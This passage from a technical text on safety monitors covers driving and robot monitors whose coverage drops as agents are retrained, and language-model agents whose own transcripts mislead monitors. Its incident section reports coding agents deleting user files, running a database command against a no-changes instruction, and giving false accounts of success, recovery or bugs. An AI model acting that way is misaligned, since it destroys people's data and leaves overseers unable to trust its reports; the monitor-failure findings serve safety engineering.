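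When the agent gets control back, it may have to resume from a position that its training data don't contain, such as stationary in the middle of a corridor. A policy that has learned to repeat its previous action, like the braking car described earlier, may stay there. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by not allowing a return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the run.

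If the agent resumes, the builder must also decide what to do with the evidence the monitor has accumulated. The sequential test in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* starts again from 1 in every run, and each start adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance below 10% over ten starts, the builder can allow 1% for each, which raises the threshold from 10 to 100. In the example where the fortune grows by 10% a step, the alarm then takes 49 steps instead of 25. At 20 steps a second, that adds 1.2 seconds to the detection time.

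## Measuring the monitor again whenever the agent changes

Alarm thresholds, detection times and handover tests all apply to a monitor paired with one version of the agent. Developers often retrain learned agents, and each new version makes different mistakes. The monitor's coverage can therefore fall even if nobody has changed the monitor.

### Coverage as a weighted average

Monitor coverage, the share of the agent's hazards that the monitor detects and averts, is an average over kinds of hazard, such as blank walls, glass doors and trolleys. Each kind counts in proportion to how often this agent causes it. Let n_k be the number of hazards of kind k that the agent causes in a given time, and s_k the share of them that the monitor stops. Then

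coverage = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)
accidents = n₁(1 − s₁) + n₂(1 − s₂) + …

In an invented example, a monitor stops 90% of easy hazards and 30% of hard ones. The table compares two versions of the agent over 1,000 hours of work.

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | All hazards | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 8 | 2 | 10 | 78% | 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 |
| New agent | 1 | 4 | 5 | 42% | 0.1 + 2.8 = 2.9 |

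The new agent causes half as many hazards, but accidents rise by about a third. An engineer who assumed the monitor would still miss 22% of hazards would expect 1.1 accidents, well under half the actual number.

If the stopping rates stay fixed, accidents can rise only if some kind of hazard becomes more frequent, because the formula for accidents multiplies each frequency by a fixed number that is never negative and adds the results. Here the hard hazards doubled. If they had stayed at 2, accidents would have fallen to 1.5, even though coverage would still have dropped to 50%. Lower coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the system has become more dangerous, because the agent may have stopped making the mistakes that the monitor was good at catching.

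Stopping rates can change too, for instance if a new agent drives faster and has less time to brake. The builder can list "wall at high speed" as a separate kind, but no list is detailed enough to guarantee that old stopping rates apply to a new agent.

### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to steering and learned by trial and error for a reward (reinforcement learning). The monitor was an ordinary program that didn't learn. It compared two consecutive scans from a simulated lidar, which the controller didn't use, to estimate how fast the car was closing in on an object. If the object came within braking distance, the monitor triggered emergency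 braking.

Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five checkpoints during training, here called C1 to C5. For each of 150 starting points in the simulated city, they defined a trip through 15 other locations. They combined every trip with four traffic levels and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. The default traffic level had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

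Terrosi and colleagues first ran each controller through every scenario without the monitor, while the simulator recorded its actions until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed those actions with the monitor attached. The monitor could raise alerts throughout the replay, but its alerts braked the car only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. They chose two seconds to allow time to detect the hazard and brake from the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Earlier braking on a false alarm might have kept the car from reaching the hazard, and the replay would then not have shown whether the monitor could stop that crash.

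With doubled vehicle traffic, the results were as follows.

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed 26% less than C2. With the monitor, it crashed 18% more, because the monitor's coverage had dropped from 75% to 60%. At the other three traffic levels, C5 also crashed less than C2 without the monitor but 4% to 14% more with it.

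Averaged over the four levels, the monitored crash rate rose from 0.154 per kilometre with C2 to 0.174 with C5. Multiplying C5's own crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor missed with C2 gives 0.107, so assuming unchanged coverage would have understated the monitored crash rate by 39%.

Training did help overall, since the monitored car crashed less with C5 than with C1. But a developer who ranked the checkpoints by how well they drove without the monitor would have released C5, even though C2 was the safest with this monitor.

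False alarms changed too, rising in doubled vehicle traffic from 0.4% of simulation steps with C1 to 0.8% with C5. At ten steps a second, 0.8% is about one false alarm every 12 seconds if they are evenly spread.

### How far the result reaches

Terrosi and colleagues present their experiment as proof that the effect can occur, and make no claim about how common it is. Their car was far from roadworthy, since even C5 in default traffic crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. In the replay, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas a real car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. They suggest repeating the training to find out how often coverage falls.

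The study gives no confidence intervals. A run contains at most one crash, so each controller had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level. Even if every run had ended in a crash, the 95% interval for the 18% increase would run from a 3% decrease to a 45% increase, according to a rough calculation that treats crashes as independent. The drop in coverage is more certain, with an interval of about 10 to 20 percentage points under the same assumptions. The four traffic levels agree, which adds some support, but less than four separate experiments would, because all four used the same trips and the same five checkpoints.

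Terrosi and colleagues also don't break the crashes down by type. C5 may have caused more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly, or it may have reached familiar hazards in ways that left less time to brake.

No replication of the driving experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest result is the fall in coverage that *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* found in simulated manipulation. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found the opposite trend. They studied language-model agents that write a program for a task and checks meant to detect its failures, then improve both over several rounds. In one task, the program adjusts the number of running copies of a simulated online service. After changes to the environment, the checks missed 95% of failures in the first generation of programs, 79% in the second and 64% in the third. However,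 these agents revised the checks together with the program, while Terrosi and colleagues kept their monitor fixed. Coverage can evidently rise or fall, and a better task score isn't enough to tell which has happened.

### A procedure for each new version

The replay method turns into a routine that a builder can repeat for every release:

1. Fix the versions of the agent, the monitor and the fallback, and keep a set of scenarios with recorded starting states and random seeds.
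2. Run the old and the new agent through the same scenarios in a simulator without the monitor. Use the true state to identify each hazard and assign it to a kind.
3. Replay each hazardous run with the monitor attached, and let it intervene only from shortly before the harm. This gives the stopping rate for each kind.
4. Run every scenario again from the start with the monitor fully active. This shows the accidents that the monitor causes and the new situations that its false alarms lead to.
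5. For each kind of hazard, report how often each agent causes it, how often the monitor stops it and how many accidents remain.

The window in step 3 has to open early enough to give the fallback time to work, but not so early that false alarms count as rescues. The right window depends on the system, and the time budget for detection, decision and braking is a starting point for setting it.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for summarising such results. Safety gain is the difference in safety between the system with its monitor and the system without it. Residual hazard compares the monitored system with an ideal one, and availability cost measures the useful work lost because of the monitor. In the invented example, the safety gain falls from 7.8 to 2.1 accidents and the residual hazard rises from 2.2 to 2.9. A builder needs both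 figures, because the safety gain would also fall if the new agent were safer and the monitor had fewer accidents to prevent.

The formula for accidents also gives a quick way to test a new agent before running the full system. Suppose the builder will accept at most 2.2 accidents, the same number as before. The new agent's one easy hazard accounts for 0.1 of them, which leaves room for (2.2 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 3 hard hazards. The new agent causes 4, so it fails the test.

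If the builder can't sort the hazards into kinds, the cautious choice is to apply the monitor's worst stopping rate to all of them. With a worst rate of 30%, five hazards could lead to 3.5 accidents. To pass on this basis, an agent could cause at most three hazards in 1,000 hours.

### How many hazards a test needs

A tester needs about 320 hazards of that kind to estimate a stopping rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 140 for a rate near 90%. If the monitor stops every hazard in the test, the tester needs 59 hazards to conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, and 299 to conclude that it misses fewer than 1%.

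Comparing accident totals directly takes far more data. In the example, accidents rise from 2.2 to 2.9 per 1,000 hours. Each agent would have to work for about 82,000 hours to give an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. In that time the old agent would have about 180 accidents and the new one about 240, so the comparison is acceptable only in a simulator.

The builder can save most of this effort by measuring frequencies and stopping rates separately. About 12,000 hours per agent are enough to detect, with the same chance of success, a doubling in hard hazards from 2 to 4 per 1,000 hours. The tester can measure stopping rates on injected hazards and produce as many of them as needed. As in calibration, the injected hazards must resemble the new agent's own mistakes.

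All these numbers assume that hazards are independent, but in practice hazards cluster. In the arcade game Seaquest, Cao and colleagues found that the programs' own checks missed 52% of 168 failures. If those failures had been independent, the 95% interval would have run from about 44% to 60%. They resampled whole programs and whole environment changes and got an interval from 32% to 71%, about as wide as 25 independent failures would give. A few changes to the game had caused most of the failures. A tester who records 300 collisions with one blank wall likewise learns little about the next wall, and so should also report how many different places, seeds and training runs the hazards came from.

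### What an intervention hides

Once the system is in use, its logs lack some of the outcomes needed to measure coverage, though using them seems easier. When the monitor stops the robot in front of an obstacle, nobody finds out whether the robot would have hit it. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because a decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. A bank has the same problem when it turns down a loan, since it never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

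Suppose a month of logs contains 100 alarms, each followed by a stop, and 3 accidents without an alarm. The logs would be the same however many of the alarms were justified. If all 100 were, the monitor caught 100 of 103 hazards, a coverage of 97%. If only 6 were, it caught 6 of 9, or 67%. If none were, its coverage was zero.

Terrosi and colleagues avoided the problem because their controller had already driven every scenario without the monitor. The builder of a deployed robot can recreate the moment of the alarm in a simulator and let the agent continue, provided the simulator reproduces the conditions that mattered. The builder can also have the monitor record its alarms without acting on them, with a human supervisor ready to intervene. The supervisor's interventions hide outcomes too, but a supervisor who makes different mistakes from the monitor still supplies new information.

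The builder can also have the robot ignore a small random share of alarms in places where the worst outcome is a dented cardboard box. Suppose the robot drives on after 10 of 200 such alarms, chosen at random, and hits something 4 times. The builder would then estimate that 40% of the 200 alarms were justified. With only ten trials, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%, so a precise estimate needs many more. The result applies only to the low-risk places where the builder ran the test.

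*Learn With Imagination* (2023) estimates the safety violations that would have occurred during training without the safety filter and limits them, so that a policy doesn't get credit for avoiding accidents that the filter prevented. A builder can keep estimating these violations after deployment to measure how much the agent still needs its monitor.

### Retraining on the monitor's own effects

Hidden outcomes do more harm when a monitor trains on them. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a failure monitor for robot policies that keeps learning after deployment. After each episode, the monitor uses the outcome, success or failure, to refit the last layer of its network. The method assumes that this outcome is correct, but if an alarm stops the robot, the outcome doesn't show what the policy would have done.

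Suppose a robot would hit 80% of glass doors without braking, but its monitor recognises them and brakes at every one. The logs then contain many glass doors and no collisions. A new monitor trained on these logs learns that glass doors are harmless and doesn't brake, so the robot hits 80% of them. The next version learns from those collisions and brakes again, so each round of retraining reverses the previous one.

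Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). A model is performatively stable if its predictions fit the outcomes that result from acting on them, so retraining no longer changes it. The paper proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions.

Reaching a stable point doesn't make the robot safe. Suppose the robot brakes at a share of glass doors equal to the collision risk θ that the monitor predicts, and that braking always works. The collision rate is then

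0.8 × (1 − θ).

If each retrained monitor predicts the latest collision rate, the predictions go 80%, 16%, 67%, 26% and so on, and settle at 44%. The monitor is then perfectly calibrated, because the robot does hit 44% of glass doors, but braking at every door would have prevented all of these collisions.

The theory of performative prediction gives this warning in more general forms. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable points can be arbitrarily far from the best achievable result. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Agreement between a monitor's forecasts and the accident log is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes a form of retraining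 that prevents large changes between versions. For the glass doors, this would reduce the swings, but the predictions would still settle at 44%.

The remedy is to train the monitor on what would happen if it did not intervene. Here, the agent would collide at 80% of glass doors. The builder needs to label the runs that the monitor stopped by using a replay or a simulator, and should never record them as safe merely because no collision occurred.

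Old examples of danger are also worth keeping. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter alongside a changing policy and keeps earlier unsafe and near-unsafe experience in the filter's data. Otherwise the filter could forget hazards that the current policy no longer causes, and a later version of the policy might cause them again.

### Agents that come to rely on their monitor

Developers often train an agent with a safety filter already in place, so that it can learn by trial and error without breaking anything. The filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one close to it, so the agent's unsafe proposals have no bad consequences during training.

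In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They trained the agent in four ways and tested the resulting agents in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward | not tested | 91.9% |
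| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter did very well while the filter was on. With the filter off, it did worse than an agent trained with no safety measures. The safety reward solved most of this problem by penalising unsafe proposals even when the filter corrected them.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) traces the failure to two causes. Whether the agent proposes to drive at an obstacle quickly or slowly, the filter may replace the proposal with the same gentle swerve. Both proposals then lead to the same good result, so the learning algorithm can overvalue these unsafe proposals. The filter also keeps the agent away from near-collisions, so the training data don't show how to handle them.

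Gadipudi and colleagues simulated three agents crossing an area with four obstacles. When the agents were trained with the filter on and then run with it off, a standard algorithm led to a collision in 98.3% of episodes. An algorithm that learned only from the actions the agents had actually carried out reduced this to 8.0%. The researchers then added artificial near-collision states, labelled with the filter's response, to the training and saw no collisions.

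This remedy worked less well in more crowded scenes. With 16 agents, the policy had collisions in 7.0% of episodes with the artificial states and in every episode without them. The safety reward from *CBF-RL* also did much worse in these tests than in those by Yang and colleagues. In the scene with three agents and four obstacles, it led to collisions in 44% of episodes, and only 11% of agents reached their goals. This doesn't contradict the original result, because Gadipudi and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and used a different learning algorithm, but it suggests that success on a single-agent task may not carry over to crowded scenes.

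Training with a filter still has advantages. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that using a filter eliminated safety violations during training, let agents learn from less experience and improved their final performance with the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained without any knowledge of the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind, if the same filter stays in place during use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns to work with it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), policies trained without a protective shield needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as those trained with one.

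Whether an agent's reliance on the monitor is acceptable depends on how often the monitor fails. Suppose one agent proposes 10 unsafe actions in 1,000 hours and another, which has learned to rely on the monitor, proposes 500. If the monitor misses 2% of each agent's unsafe actions and every miss causes an accident, the first agent has 0.2 accidents on average and the second has 10. Coverage is 98% for both agents and doesn't show this difference, so the builder also has to report how often the monitor intervenes and test the agent in a simulator with the monitor switched off.

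Because an agent can come to rely on its monitor, changing the monitor also calls for new measurements, even if the agent stays the same. An agent that has learned to expect gentle corrections may end up in unfamiliar states when a new monitor brakes hard instead.

### When the alarms become rarer

A falling number of alarms may mean that the agent has become safer or that the monitor no longer detects its mistakes. Training the agent to avoid alarms can produce the second result without any intention to evade the monitor, because every alarm gives the learning algorithm an error signal, while a hazard that raises no alarm gives it one only if an accident follows.

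In the invented example, the old agent caused 10 hazards in 1,000 hours. The monitor caught 7.8 of them and missed 2.2. Suppose further training removes 90% of the hazards the monitor caught and none of those it missed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards with an alarm | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| Silent hazards, which become accidents | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Coverage | 78% | 26% |

Justified alarms fall by 90%, and the number of accidents doesn't change. Real training would probably remove some silent hazards too, since they often share causes with the hazards that raise alarms. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a controller on its monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further, but leave the question to future research.

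To find out why alarms have become rarer, the builder can inject a fixed set of known hazards at regular intervals. If the monitor catches as many of them as before, it still works on those kinds of hazard. The builder must also add mistakes that the current agent makes, or the test will only show that the monitor can catch mistakes the agent no longer makes. An extra sensor or a human observer should also check a random sample of moments when the monitor raised no alarm.

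Where outcomes are visible, they can also help check the monitor. In Seaquest, Cao and colleagues tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number. It missed only 7% of the failures, compared with 52% for the programs' own checks. If alarms and successes both drop, that suggests the monitor has stopped noticing failures. This comparison works for frequent, mild failures, but nobody can wait for enough serious accidents to use it for those.

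### Changes and the safety case

Companies that build safety-critical systems often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on such a case, which its owner should maintain as the product changes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles without any fault, for instance when a sensor can't recognise an object, and includes monitoring vehicles in the field. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including measures during operation. These standards are general, so builders still have to decide how to measure coverage and how much of a drop to accept.

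Specialists were still asking such questions while ISO/PAS 8800 was being prepared. In a February 2024 talk, Bondavalli (2024), a co-author of the driving experiment, showed a list of open questions credited to Professor Burton of the University of York, including which safety metrics developers should measure quantitatively and which values should count as acceptable.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned component requires assessing the agent and monitor together. The driving experiment rules out multiplying the new agent's hazard rate by the known share of hazards the monitor misses to argue that a safer agent makes a safer vehicle. They explain that this reasoning is appealing because testing the two parts separately takes much less effort than testing the whole.

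A claim about coverage should therefore name the versions of the agent, monitor and fallback, the conditions of use and the kinds of hazard. If any of these changes, the claim has to be checked again. Alarm thresholds need recalibrating for a new policy. A learned barrier certificate holds only for the policy it was tested with, because the condition in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* describes how the system moves under that policy.

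Events during operation can also reopen the safety case. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes that the response to an alarm may include considering its impact on the safety case. If the delivery robot stops because its monitor raised an alarm at a kind of obstacle the case doesn't list, the stop may have prevented an accident. But the list of hazards was incomplete, and the coverage figure left that obstacle out.

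If a new agent fails the joint assessment, the builder can improve the monitor on the hazards that have become more common, restrict where the agent works, or keep the old agent in service. In the simulated city, keeping C2 would have been safer, although C5 drove better.

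## Monitoring language-model agents that write their own record

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Software runs part of that text as commands, adds the results to a transcript, and feeds the whole transcript back to the model for its next step. The transcript contains the user's request, the commands, the tools' output, and the agent's plans, summaries and claims of success. A monitor often reads the same transcript.

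A robot's mistake can change what its monitor sees by changing the robot's physical situation. For example, a wrong turn can leave its camera facing a wall. A language-model agent also writes some of the text that its monitor reads. The observation becomes y = g(x, w), where x is the true state of the files, programs and databases, and w is everything the agent has written so far. If the agent mistakenly writes "backup complete", that sentence becomes part of w, and both the agent and the monitor may rely on it at the next step. The transcript can then describe a healthy system when the real one is damaged.

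| Entry in the record | Source | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Agent | What the agent attempted |
| Tool output | Tool | What the tool returned, which may be incomplete |
| Summary or claim of success | Agent | What the agent took to be true |
| Fresh reading of the files or database | Monitor | The state at that moment |

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. By his account, as summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one file. When the destination folder is missing, a move command may rename the file to the folder's name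 instead, so each file replaces the one before it.

Gupta couldn't find the new folder. He asked the agent to put the files back, but it kept trying to move them out of a folder that didn't exist (LatestLY, 2025).

| Step | What the agent took to be true | What a direct check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | The folder exists | No such folder |
| Move the files | The files are in the folder | Files disappearing as others replace them |
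| Restore the files | The folder holds the files | Nothing to move back |
| Explain the loss | The files are in an unknown place | All but one overwritten |

No command in this sequence looks dangerous to a monitor that treats the previous command as successful. Moving files into a folder the agent has just created, for example, is routine. Listing the directory after the first command would have exposed the failure while every file was still in place.

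The last row matters because people often treat an agent's confession as the explanation. In its final message, quoted by a user on frontpage, a copy of the discussion site Hacker News, Gemini wrote that the folder command "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". This was a guess based on the same transcript that had already misled the agent. If the moves overwrote the files, the second statement was wrong, and anyone who believed it would have searched the disk for files that no longer existed.

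If the first statement is true and the command failed without an error message, a complete log of tool output wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Another user in the same discussion describes coding tools that cut off a command's output or give the model no sign that the command failed.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Gupta, who published a post-mortem on 25 July. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) also traces the loss to a single failed command that the agent misinterpreted. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the case with a separate security flaw, so it adds little about the cause.

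### Wrong claims about damage and recovery

In the same month, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, wiped a customer's production database. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reports that the agent ran a database command despite a written instruction to make no changes without permission. A monitor could have caught this by comparing the command with the instruction, without checking whether the agent's information was correct.

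The aftermath resembles the Gemini case more closely. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no way to restore the project, but a press report quoted in flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* suggests that the platform was wrong about recovery and that the customer got the data back. It is therefore worth attempting a restore before accepting that data are gone. The press report also alleges that the tool covered up bugs with fake data, which would mislead a monitor whatever led the agent to produce it.

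An accurate record doesn't prevent the damage either. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a more recent case, in which a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but here pointed to the developer's live files. The agent followed them while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It reported the damage accurately, but only after the deletion, which took less than two minutes.

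A monitor that read only the folder names in the commands would have seen a test environment. To recognise the danger, it had to check where each junction led before the deletion began. The deletion also damaged the Git repository, which stored earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover their contents, so a check that only listed the names would have found nothing wrong.

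Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar confusion. The agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier error. In both this case and Gemini's attempted restore, the agent based its correction on another false belief, so a monitor should check corrections at least as closely as the original work.

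### Errors that make further errors more likely

A false statement in the transcript can also affect how well the agent performs afterwards. Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured this effect with a deliberately simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). (This is a different Sinha from the roboticist cited earlier.) They gave language models a dictionary that paired many five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

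All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy per turn declined. Sinha and colleagues judged each update by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just one wrong total carried forward. They considered two explanations. The model might cope badly with long inputs, or its own earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely.

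To separate the effect of input length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the input. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect in this condition. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

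Qwen3's "thinking" models, which write out extended reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy. Instructing an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough to prevent the effect.

It is unclear how far this protection extends. In the sums, the conversation still contains every number needed for the right answer. After a silent failure like Gemini's, the missing fact is on the disk, so reasoning about the transcript cannot recover it.

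Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three sets of more realistic agent tasks. They judged that the agent's earlier errors contributed to later ones in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These estimates are rough because they depend on a reader's judgment of which steps were mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested models available in 2025 and present their results as observations about those models that could change with further training.

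Asking models to recheck their earlier work on the running total helped one model family at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, but this suits only tasks in which older turns don't matter.

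Self-conditioning makes an agent's mistakes cluster, and, as with robots, the monitor's calibration data may contain few of the situations that follow a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models that continued a record, so their results don't show whether a monitoring model that reads such a record also becomes less accurate.

### What one transcript cannot show

Some safety questions concern what the agent would have done in a different run. Suppose an assistant serves several customers, and when one of them asks which delivery address it has stored for her, it gives a plausible one. A monitor that reads only this exchange can't tell whether the address is hers or another customer's. To detect a leak, someone could change the other customer's data, repeat the request and check whether the answer changes.

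Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how well monitors do on such questions. The starting point is the limit on error rates given earlier for monitors with ambiguous input, with δ now measuring how far transcripts with and without a leak differ. Stated as balanced accuracy, it becomes

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + δ/2.

The best possible score is therefore 50% at δ = 0, 75% at δ = 0.5 and 100% at δ = 1. Xu calls the difference between this limit and a monitor's actual score the oversight gap.

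To know δ exactly, Xu built the transcripts from 40 kinds of personal data, each with four interchangeable values. For δ = 0, the test draws two values and randomly assigns one to the customer and the other to somebody else. The displayed value is then equally likely to be any of the four, with or without a leak. To raise δ, Xu made a share of the leaked values the wrong kind of data, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, and δ equals that share.

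Nine language models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, served as monitors. At δ = 0 they all scored about 50%, the best any monitor could do. At δ = 1, where every leak was a value of the wrong kind, a 20-line program scored 100%. The models averaged 60.9%, and individual models fell 30 to 49 points short of 100%.

Most of the shortfall arose because the models hadn't been told what to look for. Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, and the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence changed nothing at δ = 0, as the limit requires. More capable models didn't clearly do better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

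When both kinds of transcript look the same, the monitor needs more information. The overseer can get it by replaying the request with only the other customer's data changed, then comparing the answers. Xu tested this with and without an explicit rule for comparing the answers.

| What the monitor receives | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
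| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The figures are average balanced accuracies, and those in the last row come from six models. Asking a model to imagine the second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four values. The models usually repeated the value they had just read. The real second run helped much more when the monitor also had a rule for using it.

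A single replay can miss a leak by coincidence if the second customer happens to have the same value as the first. With four equally likely values and k runs in total, all k runs show the same value with a probability of

1 / 4^(k − 1).

The expected miss rate is 25% for two runs and 1.6% for four, so with no false alarms, balanced accuracy should be 87.5% and 99.2%. Xu measured 88.4% and 99.3%.

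The overseer must also choose which parts of the answers to compare. Language models reword their answers from run to run, so a difference in wording alone could raise an alarm. When the monitor compared only the requested value, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of those passing leaks but raised a false alarm in 75.7% of clean sessions.

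Replay works better for some questions and models than for others. Xu also asked monitors to recognise assistants that agree with whatever the user thinks, and gave them a second run in which the user held the opposite opinion. The average with a rule was 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 50%, although it had scored in the high nineties on data leaks. In 16-turn sessions, the average for leaks was 86.3%. As sessions grew longer, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved.

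Most of these transcripts were synthetic, and the models Xu names are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Xu repeated the leak test on transcripts from real server software with a known fault and got a similar result, 92.6% with a second run and a rule. Replaying a file-handling agent is harder, because the second run would move or delete the files again. The overseer needs a copy of the system from before the first run, and that copy must not contain links to the live files, as the cleanup with the junctions shows.

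### When the evidence never reaches the decision

A monitor can also fail because of the software that connects it to the agent. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) gives an example from NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications. A detector correctly recognised a forbidden pattern and returned a positive result, but the toolkit had no instruction to block the output in response, so it let the output through.

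Liao confirmed 18 such failures in 11 groups of software projects by comparing a faulty version of the software with the repaired one in each case. In both versions, Liao placed in the exact part of the data that the repair concerned a harmless marker that should trigger the monitor. The test then recorded whether the monitor received the marker and, where the software was supposed to act, whether it did.

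| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Content is attached to an object the monitor doesn't use | A check finds a forbidden nested tool call but discards it, because only the outer message carries the label "pending" | 5 |
| A detection triggers no action | The missing block instruction in NeMo Guardrails | 5 |
| The monitor reads the wrong one of two versions | Harmless text stands beside the data for a tool call that needs checking | 4 |
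| A new kind of input escapes the check | The software adds images after the monitor has read the text | 4 |

Fourteen of the 18 faults affected a point where the software blocks content, interrupts a tool or takes similar action. The other four affected the input to a later check or a log. In five cases that Liao checked, the application's ordinary tests still passed, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the fault.

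The agent's mistakes don't cause these faults. The missing block instruction would let forbidden output through no matter which agent produced it, so neither recalibration nor a better detector would help. A hand-placed marker distinguishes these faults from problems caused by the agent's mistakes. If the marker doesn't trigger the expected action, the fault is in the monitor or its connections. If it does, but the monitor accepts a false claim that a folder exists, the agent's record has misled the monitor. The two kinds of problem can also interact. For example, a new version of the agent might start using nested tool calls and expose an existing fault.

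Liao chose cases that could be reproduced, so the 18 don't show how common such faults are. A random batch of 55 code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later search of 300 closed change requests found one more. Eight of the 18 concern newly supported kinds of input, and none shows that the monitor worked before the faulty version. Still, a marker test takes little enough effort to repeat after every software update.

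### Checking claims against the system

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands fail and the agent mistakes 30% of those failures for successes. It then records a false success for an average of three in every 1,000 commands. If these errors are independent, a task of 50 commands has a 14% chance of containing at least one false success. Self-conditioning could make several false successes in the same task more likely.

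The most direct protection is to read the system's state after each consequential action, before the agent takes the next one. An action is consequential if it destroys, overwrites or sends something, or if later actions depend on it. Creating a folder is harmless in itself, but Gemini's later file moves relied on the folder existing.

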